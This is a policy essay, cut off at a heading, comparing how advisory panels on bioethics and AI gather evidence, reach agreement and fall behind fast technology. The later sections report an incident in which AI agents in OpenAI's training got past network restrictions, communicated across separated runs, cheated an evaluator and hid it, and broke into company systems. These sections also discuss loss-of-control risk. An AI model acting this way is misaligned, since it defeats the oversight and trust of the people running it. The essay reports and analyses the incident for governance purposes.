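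Commissioned research is still useful for questions that outsiders can observe, such as how hospitals use AI or how employers respond to it. A panel could also pay an evaluator to test models already on sale. This would be an improvement, because developers now choose even their outside assessors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The paper proposes a separate body to accredit and fund assessors. But an outside evaluator, whoever pays, still needs the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model, and the UN panel has no new UN money to hire one.

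### What developers know and outsiders don't

In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of pretraining loss that the public had never seen, which gives some idea of how much a panel can miss. In pretraining, the first of two main stages in building a language model, the model works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next word or piece of a word from what came before. Pretraining loss measures how bad those predictions are on text that the developer has kept out of training. The loss is higher when the model gave less probability to the piece that actually came next.

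Perplexity measures the same thing as loss, on a scale that is easier to picture. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two fall together. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers, which teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss does not measure the gains from that stage.

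OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). They cover 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of code from OpenAI's codebase. He wrote that publishing them had taken some thought, since they show competitors where OpenAI stands, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. In the commentary *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), independent researcher Raschka called the release "great and rare transparency" from a closed lab.

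Two days later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), which fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

There are several reasons for caution about that figure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that OpenAI concedes its test set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. It also points out that GPT-4o splits text into pieces differently from GPT-4, which can shift the scores. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw suggests a one-time catch-up rather than a lasting change of pace. On this account, OpenAI had failed to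 scale up pretraining for two years. Once it fixed the problem, it applied two years of accumulated research at about the same time, then added computing power it had not yet used. This would look like an acceleration on the chart but might not continue.

Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A panel that had watched only pretraining loss from 2023 to 2025 would have concluded that OpenAI was making little progress, even though its models were improving quickly.

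Even so, the disclosure was important for anyone advising on AI rules. The faster fall began in about February 2026, and outsiders learned of it about nine months later. The UN panel published its preliminary report in July without these figures, and more expert members would not have helped, because the figures were private. METR's analysts found the change of pace in only two days, using 13 data points. They could not determine its cause from those data, and they discussed what further information would help.

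Anthropic followed on 4 December, when its chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and acknowledged that labs rarely share such data. But a panel could not compare the two curves directly, because developers split text differently and test on different data, so the same score may not mean the same thing at both companies. Advisers can use each curve to see how fast that company is moving, provided it keeps publishing and doesn't change the test.

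### What government testers can see

Some government bodies work directly with models and have far more access than an advisory panel normally gets. Britain set up its AI Security Institute after the 2023 AI summit to test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and the risk of misuse. It employs its own technical staff, and developers have let it examine models before release. Sometimes it tests them with their safeguards switched off, as it did this year when two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. Its American counterpart signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly published pre-release tests of a model from each company. An advisory panel could not have produced those results by reading, because the models were not yet public.

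Companies provide this access voluntarily, and it has proved easy to interrupt. In September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that the British institute, one of the best-equipped government testers in the world, would not get to test the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release. It reversed that request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account of a Telegraph story carried by The Straits Times.

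The American centre has been weaker still. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and sits in the Commerce Department. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials there could soften the findings to suit the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money.

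The wider American system is also voluntary. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the text. In October a presidential task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The government receives such reports only after something has gone wrong, whereas a test before release can find a danger in time to act on it.

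An advisory panel could get some of this access by asking government testers for their results. This would be cheaper than building a laboratory, and testers could remove commercial secrets or dangerous details before sharing. But the panel would then depend on the testers' independence as well as its own, and a tester that has stopped publishing may not be free to share privately either. The EU's scientific panel can get information more directly, by asking the European Commission to use its legal power to demand it from a developer.

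## How members who disagree settle on a text

Morris Abram, who chaired the President's Commission, and the lawyer Susan Wolf argued in 1984 that a commission needs agreement more than a court or a legislature does. A majority of judges can bind people, but a commission can only persuade, and they thought that a divided one merely voices possible arguments. The philosopher Benjamin adds in *The Value of Consensus* (1995) that agreement carries more weight when the members started far apart. That is one reason to appoint people with different views, though their differences also make agreement harder to reach.

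### Agreeing on cases before reasons

The eleven members of the National Commission held opposing views on abortion. They included Kenneth Ryan, the Harvard obstetrician who chaired it, and David Louisell, a law professor firmly opposed to abortion. Their first report, on research involving fetuses, was due four months after they took office. They met in public every month, on a Friday and Saturday, and had dinner together on the Friday night. Gray thinks these habits taught them to take one another seriously. The staff drafted text from the meeting transcripts, and the members often went through it line by line to check that it matched what they had agreed. They published dissents where they still disagreed.

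Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked with the commission, describes in *Equity and Principles* (1982) how its members reached agreement. Five members were scientists and six were not, and one commentator expected "matters of eternal principle" to come down to a vote of six to five, but the members never split along that line. They took one difficult kind of case at a time and compared it with clearer ones. In this way they came close to agreement even on details, such as how researchers should obtain consent for studies of five-year-old children. They diverged only when each of them named the principles behind a recommendation, because the Catholics cited Catholic principles and the humanists cited humanist ones. Toulmin concluded that they were surer of their shared judgments than of the principles that supposedly justified them.

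Albert Jonsen, an ethicist who sat on the commission, drew a similar lesson. He and Toulmin later defended reasoning from clear cases to harder ones in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988).

Agreeing on cases without agreeing on reasons works best when members have familiar cases to start from. Medicine had decades of experiments that nearly everyone judged acceptable or appalling, while an AI panel has far fewer. Such an agreement also gives little guidance when the technology changes and raises cases the members never discussed. The National Commission partly addressed this problem by agreeing on a few broad principles in the *Belmont Report*, but an AI panel would meet new cases much sooner.

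When members cannot agree even on cases, each side can give something up. Benjamin's example is the Warnock Committee, which recommended allowing research on human embryos only until 14 days after fertilisation. Some members thought an embryo had the same moral status as an adult, while others gave it much less and cared more about the medical benefits. Those who accepted the compromise kept their own moral views. A minority rejected it and wrote a separate report. Benjamin thinks the limit was specific enough to use and hard to reject reasonably, but people who regard embryo research as killing would say they can reasonably reject it.

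### Publishing the split over cloning

President George W. Bush told his Council on Bioethics that an "overriding concern to find consensus" need not constrain it. The council's *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) accordingly set out its members' disagreement. The members unanimously supported a federal ban on cloning to produce children. They split over cloning for research, in which scientists would create a cloned embryo and destroy it by taking its stem cells. Ten members wanted a four-year moratorium covering publicly and privately funded researchers. Seven wanted the research to go ahead under strict federal regulation. CBS News' *Bush Advisers Reject Cloning Ban* reported that the eighteenth member had missed most of the meetings and took no position.

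Each side wrote its own case in the first person. The seven supporters appealed to the duty to relieve suffering. Most of them thought an early embryo deserved special respect, though less than a person, and would have allowed research only up to 14 days of development. A few saw no special moral problem. The opponents thought it wrong to create human life in order to use and destroy it, called the medical benefits speculative, and feared that approval would open the way to cloned children.

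The majority of ten was a coalition. The American Society for Cell Biology, whose former president Elizabeth Blackburn sat on the council, reported in *Bioethics Council Releases Mixed Cloning Report* (2002) that the council first divided three ways. Seven members favoured regulated research, seven an outright ban and three a moratorium, until last-minute manoeuvring joined the ban and moratorium groups. Walen (2002), in *Cloning for Research and Therapy, Not to Produce Children*, also counts seven of the ten as wanting an eventual ban. The three who favoured a moratorium therefore decided the outcome. The headline count of ten to seven made the council look more hostile to the research than it was, since ten of the 17 who took a position did not favour a permanent ban.

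A published split gives legislators both arguments in full and an accurate count of members on each side, which is more than a vague compromise would give them. But Congress enacted neither recommendation, nor even the ban on cloning to produce children that the whole council supported. Open dissent can also put the dissenters' positions at risk. Elizabeth Blackburn, who criticized the moratorium in a statement printed with the report, was one of the two members the White House replaced in 2004.

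The Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee never reached the point of disagreeing over a text because its overseers in Congress deadlocked first. A founder could keep a similar deadlock from stopping a commission's work by letting the remaining members continue when the people who fill vacancies cannot agree.

### Who approves the final wording

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, scientists write the long chapters, and government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that their chapters do not support. A government that has approved a finding cannot easily dispute it later, which helps in negotiations. But delegates can remove what they dislike. In 2014 they cut most of a passage on international cooperation from one summary, and Robert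 Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter behind it, protested publicly. The chapter stayed intact, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summaries.

The International AI Safety Report gives governments much less control. Bengio and colleagues state that the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for it, and that the writers jointly have full discretion over the content. Experts nominated by governments provide only technical feedback. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies also comment on the draft, and the writers decide which comments to incorporate. Because the report recommends no policy, people who want strict regulation and people who want none can both contribute. The 2026 edition also covers fewer subjects than the previous one, leaving out bias, privacy and copyright.

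This arrangement lets the writers finish without bargaining over each sentence, which helps when the evidence goes out of date within months. It also commits nobody to the findings. A government that nominated an adviser can ignore them, and the text carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, even the chair. The chair's judgment matters more than it would in the IPCC, so critics are likely to target the chair as well as the text.

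### What agreement can cost

Some former staff of the President's Commission still resented its 1981 report *Defining Death* when Gray surveyed them twelve years later. The dispute was largely among the staff, over rival definitions of brain death. One said that the executive director, Alexander Capron, had fixed ideas and that "staff dissent was largely suppressed". Another thought the commission was set on upholding the emerging consensus whether or not it had a theoretical basis. These are recollections from the losing side, but Gray notes that several published critiques support them. Respondents still agreed that the report had influenced state law, and most states adopted its definition. Legislators needed one definition, and a report that offered three would have been much harder to adopt. The commission could still have recommended one and printed the objections, as the National Commission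 did with its dissents.

Many of the staff wanted the commission's report on access to health care to say that people have a right to care, but Capron and most of the members did not. They settled on the weaker claim that society has an obligation to provide access. The scholar Ronald Bayer complained that this took away the language poor patients could use to press their demands. The philosopher Baruch Brody thought the members should have set out several theories of justice, with the consequences of each, and asked the public to choose. Others told Gray that the argument from society's obligation had become influential. Still, readers could not tell from the agreed wording how deep the disagreement was.

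Groups can also agree too early because members value unity more than testing the alternatives, a habit the psychologist Irving Janis called groupthink. To prevent this, Benjamin reports, a chair can ask for doubts or appoint members to argue against the majority, and the group can check second-hand information. A panel can also admit that it has no answer. When an ethics committee advising on organ transplants could not agree whether abstinent alcoholics should compete equally for scarce livers, it said so and printed the arguments on each side.

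### The UN panel's definition of AI

In July 2026 the writer Eryk Salvaggio accused the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI of leaving people out of its definition of AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares that definition with three earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and are "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The EU's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design but not the human-defined objectives. In their preliminary report, the UN panel's 40 members agreed on a definition that describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor anyone who designs the systems.

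Salvaggio argues that this wording presents companies' choices as properties of machines, and that describing data as "experience" makes the machines sound human. Governments will use the report as a reference, so the omission could spread into their laws. He links the wording to Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and has warned that AI could threaten human survival. Salvaggio thinks such warnings draw attention to what a system can do and away from the people who built it, which also suits the industry.

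The historical comparison weakens the charge against Bengio, because the OECD had dropped human-defined objectives from its definition of AI years before the panel existed. There is also a technical reason to drop them. Modern systems learn much of their behaviour from data, and some pursue aims that nobody chose, so a definition that required human-defined objectives might exclude the systems that most worry regulators.

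A definition of AI does not have to settle who is responsible for it. The EU AI Act's definition also leaves out human-defined objectives, yet the Act places duties on the companies that provide and use AI systems. Salvaggio quotes the UN report's statement that design and deployment decisions are "the primary drivers of harm", though he thinks the rest of the report undermines it. He seems right about the wording but seems to overstate its effects. The panel could address most of his criticism in its next report by adding a sentence saying that people design, train and deploy these systems.

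### The 1994 embryo panel

A panel can settle its disagreements and still misjudge the politics outside it. The NIH's 19-member Human Embryo Research Panel deliberated for eight months. According to BioWorld's *Clinton Rejects Creation of Embryos for Research*, the panel concluded that an embryo deserves serious moral consideration but does not have the moral status of the infants, children and adults whom research might help. Most research embryos came from couples who had finished fertility treatment. The panel would also have allowed federal money for creating new ones under strict conditions, for instance when scientists could not validly study fertilisation any other way.

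The panel reported in September 1994, and in November the Republicans won both houses of Congress. On 2 December an advisory committee to the NIH director unanimously urged him to adopt the panel's guidelines. President Clinton rejected their most controversial part the same day. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1994), he said he had directed NIH not to fund the creation of embryos for research, and he promised a new national commission on bioethics. An emailed copy, the White House's *President on NIH and Human Embryo Research* (1994), bears the time 7.18 p.m.

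Brigid Hogan, the panel's co-chair for science, called President Clinton's action on embryos "clearly a political decision". According to Hoke's *President's Action On Embryos Drawing Fire From Scientists*, many researchers thought Clinton was appeasing the new Congress. Hogan also blamed public misunderstanding. The panel was studying small clusters of cells, yet its members received letters with photographs of aborted fetuses 8 to 12 weeks old.

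The law professor Patricia King, a member of the committee on radiation experiments, says in *Credibility, Persuasiveness, and Effectiveness* that members of ethics committees, who mostly come from universities, give too little thought to the social and political setting in which they advise. Yet a panel that recommends only what a president already accepts has little reason to exist. The embryo panel's guidelines allowed Clinton to refuse one part and leave NIH free to consider the rest, including research on spare embryos. An AI panel could likewise write its most contested proposal so that it can be rejected without rejecting the others.

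### Adding randomly chosen citizens

Scheinerman's *Resurrecting the Presidential Commission For The Study of Bioethical Issues* urged the Biden administration to revive the commission and to add to each of its projects a group of randomly selected citizens, who would question the experts and deliberate among themselves. Scheinerman argues that the citizens would bring experience that experts lack, that the public would trust a process that included people like themselves, and that such discussion tends to reduce polarisation. She prefers it to Capron's idea of inviting comments online, because organised groups and people with spare time dominate open comment. Denmark has used citizens' conferences to assess medical technologies, and British Columbia held public deliberations on storing biological samples in 2008.

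Ireland went further on abortion, the issue that had divided the National Commission. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising it, and the following year about two-thirds of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. Unlike most advisory panels, however, that assembly had a referendum ahead of it.

Random selection has its own weaknesses. Most people decline the invitation, so organisers have to balance the group afterwards by age, region and education. Whoever chooses the experts who brief the citizens can also steer the citizens by leaving some experts out. Recruiting and briefing take months, which would slow an AI panel further, and a few weekends of teaching would not equip citizens to judge whether a developer had tested a model properly.

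Citizens are better placed than experts to judge which risks are worth taking and who should bear them, since technical knowledge does not settle those questions. An expert panel could establish what AI systems do and pass such questions to a citizens' group that meets alongside it. Benjamin points out that a panel needs a broad range of views but must stay small enough to work, and a separate group would supply some of that breadth without enlarging the panel. If the same citizens met every year, they could weigh new evidence without anyone having to recruit a new group and teach it the basics each time, although they would gradually become less like the public they were chosen to represent.

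## How long advice takes, and how far AI moves meanwhile

A citizens' group would add months to a panel's work, but panels have often lost more time after reporting than before. The table shows, for seven reports, the time from the start of work (the request, the appointment or the first meeting) to the report, and from the report to any rule that followed.

| Body and subject | Start of work to report | Report to rule |
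|---|---|---|
| National Commission, research on fetuses | Four to five months (December 1974 to spring 1975) | About three months (federal regulations, August 1975) |
| President's Commission, *Defining Death* | 18 months (January 1980 to July 1981) | Varied, as each state passed its own law |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission, cloning | 15 weeks (February to June 1997) | No federal law |
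| Obama's commission, synthetic biology | Seven months (May to December 2010) | None, since it saw no need for new regulation |
| Warnock Committee, assisted reproduction | Two years (July 1982 to July 1984) | Six years to the Act (November 1990), seven until licensing began |
| California working group, frontier AI | Nine months (September 2024 to June 2025) | Three months to signature, six to taking effect (January 2026) |
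| UN panel, preliminary report on AI | Four and a half months (February to July 2026) | None, since its remit excludes recommendations |

The quickest path to a federal rule began in 1974, when Congress barred most federally funded research on living fetuses until the National Commission had made its recommendations. Scientists therefore wanted an answer soon, and their work could not get ahead of the commission while it deliberated. In Britain, IVF clinics went on treating patients for the six years that ministers and Parliament took to act on the Warnock report. Two medical bodies ran a voluntary licensing scheme from 1985 to cover the gap.

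### The 1997 cloning report

On 23 February 1997 the press reported that scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult ewe's cell. The next day President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission to report on the legal and ethical issues within 90 days. In early March he barred federal money for cloning a human being and asked private laboratories to hold off voluntarily. The commission delivered *Cloning Human Beings* on 9 June, about two weeks late.

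The commission could work that fast because it already existed. Its members had been meeting since October 1996 under Harold Shapiro, an economist and the president of Princeton University, and they had a staff who could commission papers at once. In March the members heard from scientists and from Protestant, Catholic, Jewish and Muslim scholars.

The commission's ninety days were enough to establish the facts about cloning but not to settle the ethical questions. Some people feared that cloning would burden a child with a copied identity, or encourage parents to treat children as products. Others thought these harms speculative and could imagine couples with good reasons to use the technique. The members did not resolve this disagreement, but they agreed that cloning a child would be dangerous. The Roslin team had started with 277 reconstructed eggs, obtained 29 embryos fit to implant,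 and ended with one live lamb. The commission concluded that, for the time being, it was morally unacceptable for anyone to try to create a child this way, whether with public or private money.

A conclusion that rests on safety may no longer hold when the technique improves, so the members recommended a federal ban with a sunset clause, which would end it after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Before then, an oversight body would report on the state of the science and on the ethical questions the commission had left open. The members also asked Congress to word the ban narrowly so that it would not cover the cloning of cells, DNA or animals.

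On the day the report came out, Clinton sent Congress a bill with a five-year limit, but Congress did not pass it. Leon Kass, who later chaired President Bush's council, argued that same month that cloning a child would be wrong even if it were safe, and wanted a permanent ban. Many legislators also wanted to outlaw cloned embryos for research, a subject the commission had deliberately left out. In January 1998 a Chicago physicist, Richard Seed, announced that he would clone babies, and Republican senators rushed a permanent ban on all human cloning, including cloned embryos, to the Senate floor. Patient groups and biotechnology firms objected. On 11 February the Senate voted 54 to 42 against ending debate on the bill. The House passed similar bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not pass them.

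California came closest to following the commission's plan. In October 1997 it enacted a five-year ban on cloning a child and provided for a committee to advise on what should come next. The committee reported in early 2002, and the legislature made the ban permanent that year.

The narrow safety argument let the commission agree on a text in 15 weeks, but it left the larger dispute to Congress, where that dispute killed the bill. The bill's failure did little harm because the technique improved slowly. Chinese scientists first cloned monkeys by Dolly's method in 2018, and they transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to produce two surviving animals. By then, the commission's judgment that the method was unsafe had held for several times the five-year limit. A safety judgment about a frontier AI model goes out of date much sooner.

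### How much a capability grows during a lag

If a capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in a lag of *L* months. The UN panel puts the doubling time for the length of software tasks that AI can complete at four to seven months. A 12-month lag therefore contains 1.7 doublings at the slow end and three at the fast end, so the length grows by a factor of 3.3 to 8. In 24 months it grows by a factor of 11 to 64.

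| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.6 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 3.9 times | 4.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 6.1 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 37 times | 64 times |

The middle column uses a rate from a chart in the July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The chart shows task length doubling every 6.6 months before October 2024 and every 4.6 months since.

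Suppose a panel gathers its evidence when the best model can complete tasks that take a person two hours. If the rule took effect 12 months later, the best model would by then be able to complete tasks of 6.5 to 16 hours. The panel would have written the rule for a system that could do short tasks under supervision, but officials would apply it to one that could do a day's work or more alone.

Growth is exponential in the lag, so shortening a long lag helps most. At the fastest rate, cutting the lag from 24 months to 12 reduces growth from 64-fold to 8-fold, and cutting it to six months reduces growth to 2.8-fold. A short lag also makes the panel's forecast less sensitive to an error in the doubling time. At 12 months, the fast estimate of growth is about two and a half times the slow one. At 24 months, it is six times the slow one, and few panels could recommend a sensible numerical limit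 without knowing whether capability will have grown 11-fold or 64-fold.

If the last evidence in the California group's report dates from about March 2025, the lag before the law took effect was around nine months, and AI task length grew 2.4 to 4.8 times in that period. Seven years passed between the Warnock Committee's report and the start of licensing. At the UN panel's rates, AI task length would grow between 4,000 and two million times in seven years. This comparison shows how much the committee benefited from the slower pace of embryology, but it is not a forecast, since the trend is unlikely to hold that long.

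### What the task-length measure shows

The doubling times come from METR, a non-profit evaluator, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task's length is an average of their successful times. An AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50 per cent.

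A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster. The model's 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, like a newly hired contractor, and an experienced employee would often be quicker.

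The bigger limitation is that the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. A panel also cannot tell from this measure whether a model is dangerous. After eightfold growth in task length, models might be much better at breaking into computer networks but no better at giving medical advice.

The best models had also become too capable for the test to measure reliably. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology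 Review article, the team added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

To check how far the trend can be trusted, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Part of the earlier progress was therefore easier to achieve. However, the leading models had passed 30 minutes by January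 2025, and the doubling time has been shorter since then, so the easy range cannot explain the recent pace.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the times people took to complete the tasks, which METR treats as exact even when few people finished a task. Allowing for that uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could more than double or halve them. The growth arithmetic depends only on the doubling time, so these errors have little effect on it. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the results, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

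*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a more damaging criticism by comparing forecasts with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam used a general index of AI capability to estimate what task length METR's method would give for each company's models at 80 per cent success. The estimates were 33 times the length that OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times the length Google found. A constant gap would not affect the doubling time, but Naam finds that this one is widening. The task length OpenAI found grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Four months at one company is a short record, and OpenAI's agents still improved in 2026. In October they completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

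For a panel writing rules about hacking or automated software work, where a computer can check the result, a doubling time of four to five months seems a reasonable assumption. For rules about judgment, such as how far to rely on AI advice in a court or a hospital, nobody has a doubling time that a panel could use. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) left out this distinction on the day the UN report came out. The panel had written about "certain software tasks", but Reuters reported that the complexity of AI's tasks was doubling every four to seven months, without limiting this to software.

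### From yearly editions to shorter updates

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report was partly out of date when governments received it. It was completed in December 2024 and published on 29 January 2025. Between those dates, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted, OpenAI revealed its o3 model, which was much better at abstract reasoning than earlier models.

By October the gap had grown enough for the chair, Bengio, and the lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, to explain it in public. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, they wrote that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had gone from a recent development with uncertain implications to everyday tools. Leading scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5 to about 25 per cent since the start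 of the year. The length of software tasks that AI could complete had at least tripled, from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August, which implies a doubling time of about four and a half months or less. They noted that most of these gains had not needed larger training runs, which is a problem for anyone who regulates models by the size of those runs.

The First Key Update to the International AI Safety Report, a shorter report published on 15 October 2025, covered only capabilities and their implications for risks. The Second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025). The update found that the number of companies with published safety frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, though AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*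 adds that nobody yet knew how well the frameworks worked. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before a summit in India. In about a year, the project had published two full editions and two updates.

The International AI Safety Report does not appear to have published another key update since February, possibly because its writers need to prepare the next edition and Bengio has also been co-chairing the UN panel. The earlier updates showed that a panel can report more often without giving up outside review. Each covered one subject, and the writers still consulted governments' nominees, companies and civil society groups. But if updates come out only when staff have time, legislators have no date to plan around.

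### The UN panel's first report and its incident brief

The UN panel's members first met on 3 March 2026 and released their preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. They wrote it quickly by collecting published research across seven areas, from the economy to child safety. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, counted 386 references, called the report a "citation collage" and asked why one with so many sources was so "toothless". The panel's remit explains the second criticism. The first is fairer, since three months of drafting leaves little time to reconcile sources that disagree.

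Reported scores on an AI test can differ between sources. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Bengio and his co-writers put the best score at the start of 2025 at about 10 per cent. The UN report puts it at 19 per cent in January 2025, rising to 88 per cent in 2026. The two 2025 figures probably come from different versions or settings of the test. Either would give a minister the right idea of the direction of change, but a regulator who wanted to tie a duty to a score would need to know which one to use.

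The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI then tried something faster, a thematic brief. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* came out on 21 September 2026, about two months after the events it covers had ended. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. According to the brief's page, it draws on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research.

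The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered two readings of the incident. The obvious one was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, and the more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio described three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together in a real system that summer. The panel set out methods that aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity use to manage risk, but it made no recommendations and did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

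### What short reports lose

The brief drew criticism within about two weeks. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel treated an ordinary failure of secure design and oversight as a mystery about machines. Dignum had sat on an earlier UN advisory body on AI. The three think the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do: it gave them a fixed goal, blocked the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few limits, so harmful shortcuts were the logical route. They object to passages in the brief that attribute motives to agents, such as one saying that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the sake of the group. They also think existing corporate liability law gives governments enough reason to act, without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe.

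The criticism is partly unfair. The panel's press release gives poor cybersecurity as the default explanation, and the brief discusses liability, though it stresses how hard liability would be to apply. The brief also includes a note at the start that words such as "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". This partly answers Salvaggio's earlier complaint that the panel's definition of AI left people out. But Tucker and colleagues are right that the note does not fix the language that follows. With another month, an editor would probably have caught several of those phrases.

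The panel had published the brief as an "advance unedited version", timed for the week when world leaders gathered at the General Assembly. It plans to post corrected versions at the same address and keep the earlier ones available. Part of the review therefore happens after publication, which can work well when critics respond as quickly as these did. But officials may read the first version while the subject is in the news and never see the corrections, so a panel that publishes this way should at least list the changes in each version.

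Short reports also depend more on whoever holds the facts. For this brief, the panel could compare the companies' accounts with METR's investigation. After another incident there may be no independent investigation within two months, and a quick brief would then largely repeat what the developer chose to disclose. The panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

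A panel's authority comes partly from how many people support its text and how carefully they worked on it. The UN panel's members describe their July report as a "broad consensus" in which nobody has to endorse every point, a weaker commitment than the IPCC's line-by-line approval. Governments that dislike the panel's findings may also be able to turn to another adviser. On the day the panel released its first report, the UN's telecommunications agency and its partners announced a separate AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by the president of Rwanda and the chief executive of the software company Salesforce.

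A short deadline does the least harm when the question is narrow and factual. The cloning commission could establish in 15 weeks that a technique was unsafe, and the UN panel could describe in two months how a set of agents had escaped their limits. Neither had time to settle the moral and political arguments that followed, over the status of embryos and over who should pay for the damage from the agents.

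## How a recommendation becomes a binding rule

A commission's recommendation binds nobody until an official, a legislature or a court adopts it. American commissions' recommendations have become binding in several ways. Most require the government to act, but a few let the recommendation take effect if the government does nothing, which helps the experts because doing nothing is usually easiest for a government.

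### The duty to respond

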